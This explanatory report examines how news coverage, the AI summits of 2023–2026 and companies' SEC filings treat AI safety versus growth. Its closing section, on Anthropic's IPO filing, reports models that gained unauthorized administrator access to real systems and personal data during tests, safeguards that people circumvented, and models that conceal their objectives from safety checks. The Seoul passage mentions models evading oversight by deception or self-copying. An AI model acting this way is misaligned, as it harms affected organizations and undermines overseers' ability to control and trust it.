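They tested this by adjusting for sentiment. Suppose two newspapers each publish 100 articles about AI, and in both of them 80% of the negative articles and 30% of the others have a cautionary moral. If the first newspaper has 40 negative articles and the second has 10, the first will have 50 cautionary articles and the second 35, a gap of 15 percentage points. The gap disappears if one compares the newspapers' negative articles and their other articles separately.

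Piper and Pearman made an equivalent adjustment for sentiment using logistic regression, which estimates how several factors change the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. Before the adjustment, cautionary morals were 15.1 points more common in North American AI stories than in those from other regions. Afterward the gap was 5.0 points, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. The adjusted results for Middle Eastern outlets were almost the same as for North American ones, so the remaining gap is with China and India.

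One problem with concluding that general negativity explains most of the gap is that the models were instructed to rate how each story represented AI, not how negative the story was as a whole. That question makes little sense for many of the comparison articles, which mention AI only in passing or matched the search by accident (as articles about Air India did). The 40.8% figure is therefore a doubtful measure of how negative North American news is in general.

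The adjustment may also remove part of what it is meant to explain. If American journalists are more worried about AI, they will portray it more negatively and also draw more cautionary morals, so comparing only stories that are equally negative about AI hides some of that worry. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 shows that negative portrayals and cautionary morals go together, but not whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. A better test would rate the overall tone of articles unrelated to AI, such as stories about housing or sport.

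The two models' results also differed considerably. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their lists of the most common keywords had a similarity of 0.32 for the top ten and 0.40 for the top hundred, which the researchers call low to moderate. GPT-4o's odds of assigning an article a cautionary moral were about half Gemini's. This difference is about as large as the unadjusted difference between Indian and North American stories, so the absolute share of cautionary stories deserves little weight. The gap between regions is more trustworthy because both models analyzed the same articles and a gap appeared in each model's results.

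Two people also checked the keywords for 100 articles and judged 96% of GPT-4o's and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But a relevant keyword can still be in the wrong category. A story about customers preferring AI they can trust, which is a version of the safety-pays claim, would count as cautionary because "trust" is on the list of cautionary keywords.

Some of the difference between the regions could come from who owns the newspapers and whom they write for, as well as from journalistic culture. The North American sources are *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *The Wall Street Journal* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*. One of the two Chinese sources is *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper that publishes in English, largely for foreigners.

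### Trade media and general news

Tone also differs between types of publication within one country. *Covering AI in Danish business* (Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, 2026) coded 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies, judging the tone of each headline and subheading. In trade media, which are written for a particular industry, 54% of the articles were positive and 11% negative, compared with 38% and 34% in national news media.

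The size of the gap between business and general news depends on how one classifies the business newspaper *Børsen*, which the comparison includes in the national group. The coding is also less reliable than the exact percentages make it seem. In a first trial on ten articles, all three coders agreed on the tone only 25% of the time. They agreed more often in a second trial, after reducing the scale from five grades to three, but they used the same ten articles, which they had already discussed. They didn't test whether the differences between types of media could be due to chance.

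Still, other studies had similar findings. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Vergeer, which found that Dutch business newspapers were generally more favorable to AI than national ones. Before ChatGPT, *The Wall Street Journal* was also considerably more positive than *The New York Times* or *The Washington Post*.

The evidence on technology publications is less clear. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 in ten outlets, including *Wired*, TechCrunch and *IEEE Spectrum*. Sentiment was generally positive, but the shares of positive and negative language have both grown since 2022, while the neutral share has shrunk. The study doesn't compare these outlets with general newspapers, and several of them write as much for consumers as for people in the industry.

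Subject matter probably explains part of the difference in tone between Danish trade and national coverage. Articles about a company's strategy made up 39% of trade coverage but only 23% of national coverage, and 60% of all strategy articles were positive. Regulation, which received more critical coverage, was the main subject of 6% of trade articles and 18% of national ones. Vestergaard and colleagues measured these differences but didn't compare the tone of trade and national articles on the same subject, so it isn't clear how much of the gap subject matter explains.

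Readership could explain why the subjects differ. A food factory manager reading a trade magazine wants to know whether a new machine works and whether competitors are buying it, while a national newspaper's readers include people whose jobs the machine might replace. In earlier research at the Constructive Institute, the Danish organization behind the report, several companies asked for more practical coverage of how businesses use AI. That fits the explanation, but these studies didn't test whether readers' preferences changed what journalists wrote. One could test this by comparing articles that the same publisher produces about the same product for two different audiences.

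Another possible reason is that reporters who cover one industry may need the same few companies for interviews and early information every month, and an angry company can stop answering. Vestergaard and colleagues had the impression that executives and enthusiastic experts dominated the articles, but they didn't code the sources. Sanguinetti's review reports that studies commonly find reliance on industry sources, but that few researchers have studied the working conditions that might cause it. In general newspapers before ChatGPT, quoting people with a stake in a product correlated with positive coverage of it, but no effect has been proven. The access explanation is untested for trade media.

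Critics of the trade press might first suspect advertising, since trade publications often sell it to the companies they write about. This explanation is also untested, because none of these studies measured advertising revenue. The Danish local newspapers are weak evidence that advertising isn't the whole explanation. None of their articles was negative, and regional newspapers were also fairly positive, although neither group is likely to depend on advertising from AI suppliers. Local pride in a successful company might explain positive coverage just as well. A proper test would track a publication's coverage of a company before and after the company starts buying advertisements, and compare it with coverage of companies that never do.

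Favorable coverage can be accurate. Vestergaard and colleagues cite a survey by the business organization Dansk Erhverv in which 73% of the member companies that used AI said it had made them more efficient, but only 27% said it had directly improved their revenue or earnings. The survey therefore supports stories about saving time more than stories that promise higher profits.

The Danish articles are mostly about companies that use AI, so they provide little evidence about competition between AI developers. They do suggest that people who follow AI mainly through trade media often read about it as a way to get ahead of competitors, and much less often about the rules and precautions that might slow that down.

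### A darker tone and a brighter future

Some studies find that coverage has become more negative, and others that it has become more hopeful. In *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Paluch (2026) found both trends in the same 14,752 American articles.

Paluch used two measures based on word counts. One compared positive with negative emotional language throughout an article, and the other compared hopeful with threatening words from a dictionary of words about the future. Paluch had predicted that both would rise, but emotional tone fell by 0.031 standard deviations a year (a standard deviation measures how much articles typically differ from one another). Talk of the future became more hopeful, as predicted, by 0.026 standard deviations a year.

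These results are compatible because an article can be gloomy about the present and hopeful about the future. A report on a lawsuit over a chatbot's bad advice might end with an investor predicting that AI will transform medicine. The lawsuit would lower the article's emotional tone, and the prediction would raise its hopefulness score. Newspapers had already mixed gloom and hope in 2021 and 2022, when they complained about clumsy AI systems but expected them to improve.

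Both changes were small, adding up to about a fifth of a standard deviation over seven years. The decline in tone was similar across the political spectrum, but centrist outlets accounted for most of the increase in hopeful talk about the future. Word counts can't distinguish a journalist's own prediction from a quoted sales pitch. Because Paluch searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence", the sample leaves out articles that mentioned ChatGPT without using that phrase.

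Paluch found no overall change in the trend of either measure in the month after ChatGPT's release, but Ryazanov and colleagues found much more talk of danger over six months. The different periods probably explain some of this gap, because ChatGPT was mainly a novelty in December 2022 and the best-known warnings came the following spring.

Coverage can become darker and still be mostly favorable. Carma, a media monitoring company, classified 57% of 12,000 articles from 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, counted 18.3% as positive and 5.1% as negative. The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable because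 the studies used different texts and methods, and most headlines are neutral even when the article isn't.

Journalists can take a darker tone about AI without questioning whether its development should continue. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics of the press had assumed. Journalists wrote about power struggles between governments, companies, experts and citizens, and compared AI to nuclear weapons. But they usually treated AI's impact as unavoidable and only its course as uncertain.

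The claim that AI is inevitable is close to the race claim. Magalhães argues that journalists ended up serving the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they could have given more space to people who called for resistance. A newspaper can therefore criticize AI companies and still support one of their most useful arguments.

The most recent articles in any of these studies are from 2025. As of early December 2026, no published content analysis appears to cover the events of late 2026, when leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Piper and Pearman expect regional habits to keep the morals of AI stories fairly stable, while Ryazanov and colleagues' results suggest that coverage can change within months. Repeating both studies on articles from late 2026 would be a good test of these two views, and a simultaneous rise in cautionary morals in all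 four regions would be especially informative.

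## AI summits and industry conferences, 2023–2026

A year after ChatGPT's release, governments began holding global summits on AI. The first four were the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), the AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), the AI Action Summit in Paris (February 2025) and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (February 2026). Many commentators describe the series as a profit-versus-safety story in which governments started out worried about danger and ended up pursuing growth. Anda Bologa, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, describes this shift as gradual and culminating in Delhi.

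Each summit produced a short public declaration, so it is possible to check how much of this is right. The table shows who signed.

| Summit | Signatories of the main declaration | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | no | no | yes |
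| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | yes | yes | yes |

### Bletchley and Seoul

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They wrote that companies developing such models had a particularly strong responsibility to make them safe. They also recommended "pro-innovation" and proportionate regulation.

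Only about 100 people attended the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*), but AI companies were well represented. Ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, joined world leaders for a session on testing models (UK government, 2023, *Safety Testing*).

The Seoul summit had a broader agenda. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three official texts. In the main one, leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". Eleven private-sector participants, including OpenAI, Meta and Samsung, joined the leaders' session, according to ANKASAM's *World Leaders Adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

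The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, in some respects the most demanding of the series. They discussed models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

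Twenty AI companies made voluntary promises, known as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, around the Seoul summit. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, the companies agreed to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, test models before and after release, and not deploy a model whose risks they couldn't adequately reduce.

### Paris and JD Vance's speech

The Paris summit's French organizers hoped to attract money to Europe's AI industry, as Dayton Daily News' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported. France announced €109 billion for AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced €50 billion in public funding and said companies would add €150 billion over five years, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). RUSI's *We Need to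 Avert an AI Safety Winter* called the summit "a successful fundraiser".

French President Emmanuel Macron said that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". This is close to the race claim, but about countries instead of companies, because Macron justified lighter rules by pointing to what others were doing. But simpler rules aren't necessarily less safe, and the remark doesn't show that Europe would have lost anything by keeping the old ones.

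US Vice President JD Vance told the other leaders, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," and said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). In the speech's best-known line, he said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories.

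Vance's speech treated profit and safety as a trade-off, but he worried that pursuing safety would make AI less profitable and less useful. He warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". People who worry about AI companies usually have the opposite concern, that the pursuit of profit makes AI less safe.

Vance also suspected large companies of wanting safety rules for selfish reasons. He said that when "a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. Critics had raised the same worry about regulatory capture after the extinction statement of 2023. The suspicion has some basis, because rules can burden small firms more than large ones. Earlier in the speech, Vance complained that the cost of complying with the EU's privacy law had led some small firms to block European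 users. But a rule that applied only to developers of the most powerful models would mostly burden large firms.

The reaction of business groups doesn't fit the suspicion very well either. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, praised the speech as "a much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue. If big companies mainly wanted safety rules to protect themselves, one might expect their lobbyists to be less pleased. (The Chamber also represents many small firms and many companies that only use AI, so this is weak evidence.)

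Near the end of the speech, Vance compared AI to a saber that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands but a tool for liberty in the right ones. He added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters". News reports tended to leave out this concession.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement, for different reasons. Vance had objected to regulation, while Britain's complaint was at least partly that the statement did too little. A British government spokesperson complained that the text wasn't practical enough and had little on global governance, according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. Bologa adds that security was an issue.

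The statement, which was the summit's main document, is mostly about access to AI, jobs, energy and the public interest (copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories praised the earlier summits' work on safety but didn't mention the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had wanted to settle before Paris. This omission is better evidence of a change in priorities than the new title, because ministers had set themselves a deadline for agreeing on the thresholds. They may have pursued that work elsewhere.

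### New Delhi

Alanoca and Okolo give attendance at India's summit as 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Delhi was the first summit open to the public. It was also openly commercial. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) reports more than $250 billion in pledges for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies. It also reports a Guinness World Record for 250,946 students who pledged within 24 hours to use AI responsibly.

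The declaration, published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs (2026), covers skills, affordable access to AI, scientific research, energy efficiency and economic growth. The only section about danger is titled "Secure and Trusted AI". In it, governments recognized the importance of security, voluntary measures led by industry, and policies "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest".

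News reports disagree about how many countries signed the New Delhi Declaration, mostly because the total kept rising and some reporters counted organizations as countries. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that India's information technology minister first announced 86 countries and two organizations, but it also refers to "88 countries and international organisations". Three days later, The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The 91 nations in its headline were 89 countries and two organizations. The ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

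Counts of the Paris signatories vary for a similar reason. The French presidency's first release, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Élysée, 2025), has 73 numbered entries, which list Estonia twice and include the UN, a consumer organization, and the AI company Hugging Face.

### Counting the words

A small content analysis can test whether growth replaced safety in the declarations. The counts below cover the main declaration from each summit (for Seoul, only the leaders' declaration), without titles or lists of signatories. "Risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based", and "innovation" includes "pro-innovation", but "safe" and "innovative" don't count. The declarations differ in length, so the figures in brackets give the rate per 1,000 words. For example, Bletchley's 12 uses of "safety" in about 1,135 words give a rate of 10.6.

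| Declaration | Words (approx.) | Safety | Risk | Innovation | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 18 (15.9) | 2 (1.8) | 2 (1.8) |
| Seoul | 680 | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.9) | 3 (4.4) | 0 (0.0) |
| Paris | 795 | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.3) | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) |
| New Delhi | 915 | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) | 4 (4.4) | 2 (2.2) |

The summit declarations support the part of the usual story that says safety became less prominent. Between the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, "risk" became much rarer, while "safety" became slightly more frequent. Neither word appears in the Delhi declaration.

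Governments stopped writing about safety in the summit declarations, but they did not write noticeably more about growth. The word "growth" appears twice in both the Bletchley and Delhi declarations, and one of the Delhi uses is in a heading. "Innovation" became more common between Bletchley and Seoul, but its rate has been roughly flat since. Much of the Delhi text is about access, skills and sharing resources.

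These numbers are small enough that one extra sentence could change some of them considerably. They also depend on which words are counted. Including "safe" raises the rate to 13.2 for Bletchley, 17.6 for Seoul and 7.5 for Paris, though Delhi stays at zero.

Sunil Abraham's published counts of "safe" and "safety" suggest a far steeper fall, from 82 uses for Bletchley to 38 for Seoul, 6 for Paris and none for Delhi. The Paris figure matches the main statement, but the Bletchley declaration contains only 15 such words and the Seoul leaders' declaration only 12. The larger figures appear to combine several documents from each summit. Bletchley, for example, also produced the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023) and the statement on safety testing.

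Pooling a summit's documents can be reasonable, since it covers more of what the summit produced, but the chair's summary was a statement by the British government alone. Comparing several documents from one summit with a single document from another is a bigger problem. By Abraham's figures, safety language fell by 93% between Bletchley and Paris, but in the main declarations alone, adjusted for length, it fell by 43%. Abraham's table also lists no words beginning with "open" for Delhi, although the Delhi declaration endorses "Open-source AI applications".

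### What the counts miss

Word counts don't show whether a writer is for or against something. Vance used the word "safety" five times in Paris, mostly to argue against dwelling on it, while it appeared four times in the whole summit statement. Some uses in the declarations are also only parts of names. Three of the eight in Seoul's declaration are in the names of an earlier summit, a set of company promises and an accompanying statement.

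Governments can also write about safety in other words. Before the Delhi summit, India, Brazil and Japan led a working group called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The public texts don't show who preferred "secure" or why. Governments may have meant much the same thing by both words, or they may have wanted to limit the subject to protecting AI systems from attack.

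Counting only the main declarations also leaves out promises made alongside them. The company commitments in Seoul were more demanding for developers than any of the four declarations, so the count understates how much that summit had to do with safety. In Delhi, organizations and governments agreed to cooperate on testing AI systems in neglected languages and cultures, as described in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. These tests mainly check whether a system works well for more people, but they could also reveal safety failures that tests in English miss.

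Side events don't appear in the counts either. According to Alanoca and Okolo, as the official program narrowed, people concerned with ethics and safety built up their own meetings around the summits, such as AI Safety Connect. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (2026) that their side event in Delhi drew more than 400 experts. Work on safety therefore continued in Delhi, but mostly in meetings separate from those of the heads of government.

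The word "profit" appears in none of the four declarations, and no signatory acknowledged in them that making AI safer might cost a developer anything. The signatories endorsed something closer to the claim that safety pays. In Paris they wrote that economic benefits depend on "advancing Trust and Safety", and in Delhi that secure and trustworthy AI is "foundational" to maximizing those benefits.

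According to Abraham, the Seoul signatories recognized that rigid safety requirements could concentrate AI in the hands of those with the most resources, but the Seoul Declaration contains no such statement. Diplomats have an obvious reason to avoid claiming a trade-off, since agreeing that two goals support each other is easier than agreeing on which to sacrifice.

### Why the language changed

Some critics think companies have taken over the summits. Nimalan Nadesalingam, a business academic, argues in *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?* that the summits have come to resemble trade fairs where technology firms lobby governments. Nadesalingam says around 150 academics attended the Delhi summit, compared with many hundreds of people from industry. Hickok and colleagues also compare the summits to trade shows, and report that the organizers didn't admit civil society groups on the day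 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, spoke to heads of state and senior executives.

The critics are probably right that companies were more prominent in Delhi than anyone who might have challenged them, but it's less clear that this is why safety disappeared from the declaration. Companies also had a central place at earlier summits that were about safety. Ten AI companies met world leaders at Bletchley, where the language about danger was strongest and civil society had little access, and twenty companies made safety promises in Seoul.

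"Takeover" also suggests that governments resisted, but in Paris political leaders themselves solicited investment and announced lighter rules. Evidence that companies had asked for particular words to be cut from a draft would make the takeover theory much stronger.

A more sympathetic explanation is that the agenda finally reflected the needs of poorer countries. Many of them have little computing power and few AI specialists, and may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about what the next frontier model could do. Hickok and colleagues credit the Delhi summit, the first in the series held outside the richer countries, with giving more attention to access, local innovation and countries' control over their own technology. This would also explain why the declaration focuses on sharing resources, with little about growth.

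But poorer countries' needs can't explain why the G7, a club of rich countries, changed in the same way. Lawfare describes a statement in which G7 leaders put much less emphasis on global AI risks than before. They worried mainly about the strain on power grids and about being left out of the technological revolution, and didn't mention AI-powered biological threats.

It's also uncertain whether poorer countries gained much. The initiatives in the Delhi declaration are voluntary, and Hickok and colleagues note that nobody has set up a way to track them. They warn that poorer countries could end up renting models from large technology companies. Alanoca and Okolo raise a similar concern about governments building important services on systems they can't inspect. The case that these countries benefited would be stronger if, in a few years, their researchers had noticeably more computing power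 of their own.

Bologa favors a third explanation, that the organizers wanted as many signatures as possible and wrote a text that hardly anyone could object to. The Delhi declaration sets no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, both signed it, as did China and Russia.

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration despite its strong language about danger, but the United States did not sign the Paris statement, whose language was weaker. The American government had changed between the two summits. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* acknowledges that people in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing, and describes Paris as a signal that governments were adapting to election results.

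Political change in Washington and Europe's desire for investment probably explain most of what happened in Paris, and why the G7 moved in the same direction. In Delhi, the wish for a broad agreement and the host country's interests seem to have mattered more. Drafts of the Delhi declaration showing each government's objections would help settle the question.

### Safety at industry events

Companies have more influence over the program when they run the event themselves. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, holds an annual conference, GTC, for developers and customers. In the March 2025 keynote, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented data centers as "AI factories" whose output determines their owners' revenue, and predicted that annual spending on data centers would reach $1 trillion. He joked that he was the "chief revenue destroyer" because Nvidia's newest chips were so much better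 that customers would hardly want the previous ones.

Huang spoke about safety with obvious pride, but he was talking about self-driving cars. Nvidia had put seven million lines of code through a safety assessment. This fits the idea that companies promote the kinds of safety that customers pay for, since carmakers need safe cars and nobody in the audience was looking to buy protection against losing control of AI.

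The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, runs the AI for Good Summit in Geneva to promote uses of AI that serve the public. According to Alanoca and Okolo, almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, and Abeba Birhane, a researcher critical of the industry, faced censorship at the summit over her remarks about AI's effects on society. If so, the summit's public organizer and stated purpose did not guarantee much room for criticism.

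The Delhi summit combined features of both, with a government program, corporate exhibitions and investment pledges:

| Event | Organizer | Main subject | How safety came up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTC, 2025 | Nvidia | Computing power and what it can earn | As a feature of self-driving cars |
| AI for Good, 2025 | UN agency | Uses of AI that benefit the public | In disputes over how much critics could say |
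| AI Impact Summit, 2026 | Indian government | Access to AI and its economic benefits | As "secure and trusted" AI, and at side events |

Ideas also pass from business gatherings to government ones. One of the Delhi summit's main themes was that "middle powers" could offer an alternative to domination by the largest countries. Alanoca and Okolo trace the theme's prominence to a speech Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, gave weeks earlier at Davos, the annual meeting of business and political leaders.

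Three events are far too few to show how industry conferences usually discuss AI. Nvidia sells chips, so its keynote is also weak evidence about conferences held by companies that build frontier models. A proper study would take a random sample of conferences, record who paid for each one, and code the sessions for the four claims. It could then test whether events with more sponsorship from AI companies spend less time on risk and, if so, whether the difference is limited to risks that products can't fix.

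### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Governments began emphasizing AI safety again in November 2026, two months after leaders of AI companies began calling for a slowdown. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Less than two years earlier, French President Emmanuel Macron had promised simpler rules at another summit in Paris.

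The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call. Since 90 countries had signed in Delhi, that gives some support to the idea that governments have to choose between a broad agreement and one about safety. But the Paris Call isn't very demanding either, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Although the word "safety" was back in the title, the promises were weaker than those made in Seoul in 2024, when companies including Google and Meta agreed to define intolerable levels of risk and hold back models that exceeded them.

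Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed something more ambitious on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, which is closer to the concerns of Bletchley than anything in the Paris or Delhi declarations.

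Britain will seek agreement on the compact in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. If both countries signed a text that committed them to independent checks, that would be good evidence that safety and broad agreement are compatible. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The compact places no obligations on developers until governments agree on those principles.

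## What companies tell investors about AI risk, 2020–2026

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the dangers to their business in a section called "Risk Factors". This section appears in the Form S-1 they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, before they first sell stock, and in the Form 10-K they file every year afterward.

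A company risks more by misleading investors in a filing than a government does by ignoring a summit declaration. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) note in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* that false or incomplete disclosures can lead to SEC enforcement, private lawsuits or even criminal charges.

Shareholders may sue if a company's filings leave out a danger that later does real damage, but hardly anyone has a reason to complain if the filings list a danger that never materializes. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of. Filings are more reliable than speeches as a record of facts, but a long list of dangers doesn't by itself show that a company is worried.

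### From 4% to 43%

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched more than 30,000 10-K filings from over 7,000 companies for words such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in their reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. Nearly all of the increase came after 2022, when the share was about 6%. The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand and found two that weren't about AI.

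Companies listed AI as a risk more often than they described it as part of their business. About a quarter mentioned AI in the section that describes what they do. About 60% of the companies that listed AI as a risk didn't mention it in that section. Banks and real estate companies, for example, often warned about AI but seldom described it as part of their work.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect pressure from the SEC, which had repeatedly cautioned companies against "AI-washing", or making exaggerated or misleading claims about AI. Companies faced more legal risk for boasting about AI than for warning about it.

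*7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, by the business research group The Conference Board, covers only companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The share of these companies that disclosed AI as a material risk, meaning one important enough to matter to investors, rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

The two studies are not comparable enough to show that warnings jumped from 43% to 72% in a year. Large companies have more lawyers and more uses for AI than the small firms and investment funds that make up much of the wider sample. The studies also label years differently. Most companies file their report for 2024 in early 2025, so one study's "2024" and the other's "2025" refer largely to the same filings. The studies may also differ in what they count as a warning, because Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted any AI keyword in the risk section,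 even in passing.

| | Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | The Conference Board |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 7,000 a year, of all sizes | S&P 500 |
| Share in filings mostly made in 2023 | About 6% | 12% |
| Share in filings mostly made in 2025 | 43% | 72% |
| Most prominent risks | Legal and competitive | Reputation, then cybersecurity |

The studies agree fairly well when their years are matched. Both found a six- or sevenfold rise in two years, and large companies were up to twice as likely as companies in general to list AI as a risk.

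Two studies seem to disagree about reputation. In one, 38% of S&P 500 companies cited it, more than any other AI risk. Cybersecurity came next at 20%, and 41 companies mentioned changing regulation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who read the filings of 50 companies closely, found that reputation received the fewest sentences of their four main categories. Both findings can be true because the first study counted companies and the second counted sentences, and a company may mention reputation only briefly. The categories also overlap. The most common reputational worry among S&P 500 companies was that AI projects would fail to deliver what the company had promised, which another researcher might classify as a competitive risk.

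### Dangers to the company and dangers to everyone else

A risk factor in a filing describes a danger to the business, so harm to the public belongs there only if it could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company. If AI put a million people out of work, the company that sold it might gain many customers without losing anything.

The 50 filings fit this logic. They often mentioned cyberattacks and fraud by people using AI, which could hurt almost any company. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of job losses caused by AI, its environmental harms or its dangerous capabilities.

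Ten of the 50 filings came from the largest listed US technology companies, including Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and several Microsoft executives had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but the researchers found no sign of that risk in these companies' filings for 2024.

The executives who signed may not have been very worried, or the lawyers may have considered extinction too remote to matter to investors in a company that mostly sold software or advertising. The absence doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence that executives' public warnings didn't automatically reach investors.

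The largest technology companies also tended to blame others for the harms they did mention. Meta, for instance, warned that it might not know about or be able to control what third parties did with AI. Much of the language was so general that almost any company could have used it.

Cognizant, an information technology company, gave investors one of the more concrete warnings when it said that testing new AI applications for security, accuracy and bias could be "complex, costly, and potentially impact our profit margins". It thus acknowledged in a legal document that safety work might reduce profit, though it had little to do with the public argument about that trade-off.

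### Anthropic's prospectus

In September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* imagined how the companies' lawyers might describe AI risk to investors. In one mock risk factor, the company gives no guarantee that its products will not "precipitate the collapse of civilization".

Anthropic published its filing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, on October 26. Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. They fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. But length is a poor measure of danger, since the risk factors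 of Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, run to 50,400 words.

The most widely quoted passage, from Anthropic's SEC filing, is more guarded than the headlines about it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic "says its products could pose" an existential risk. The passage, which the article also quotes, begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and doesn't say that Anthropic shares those concerns. It is about advanced AI in general, and the danger it describes depends on developers failing to use appropriate safeguards.

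In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

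Anthropic is far more definite about things that have already happened:

- Four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information.
- Its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.
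- Its safeguards are incomplete, and people have already got around them.
- Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are aligned may decline.
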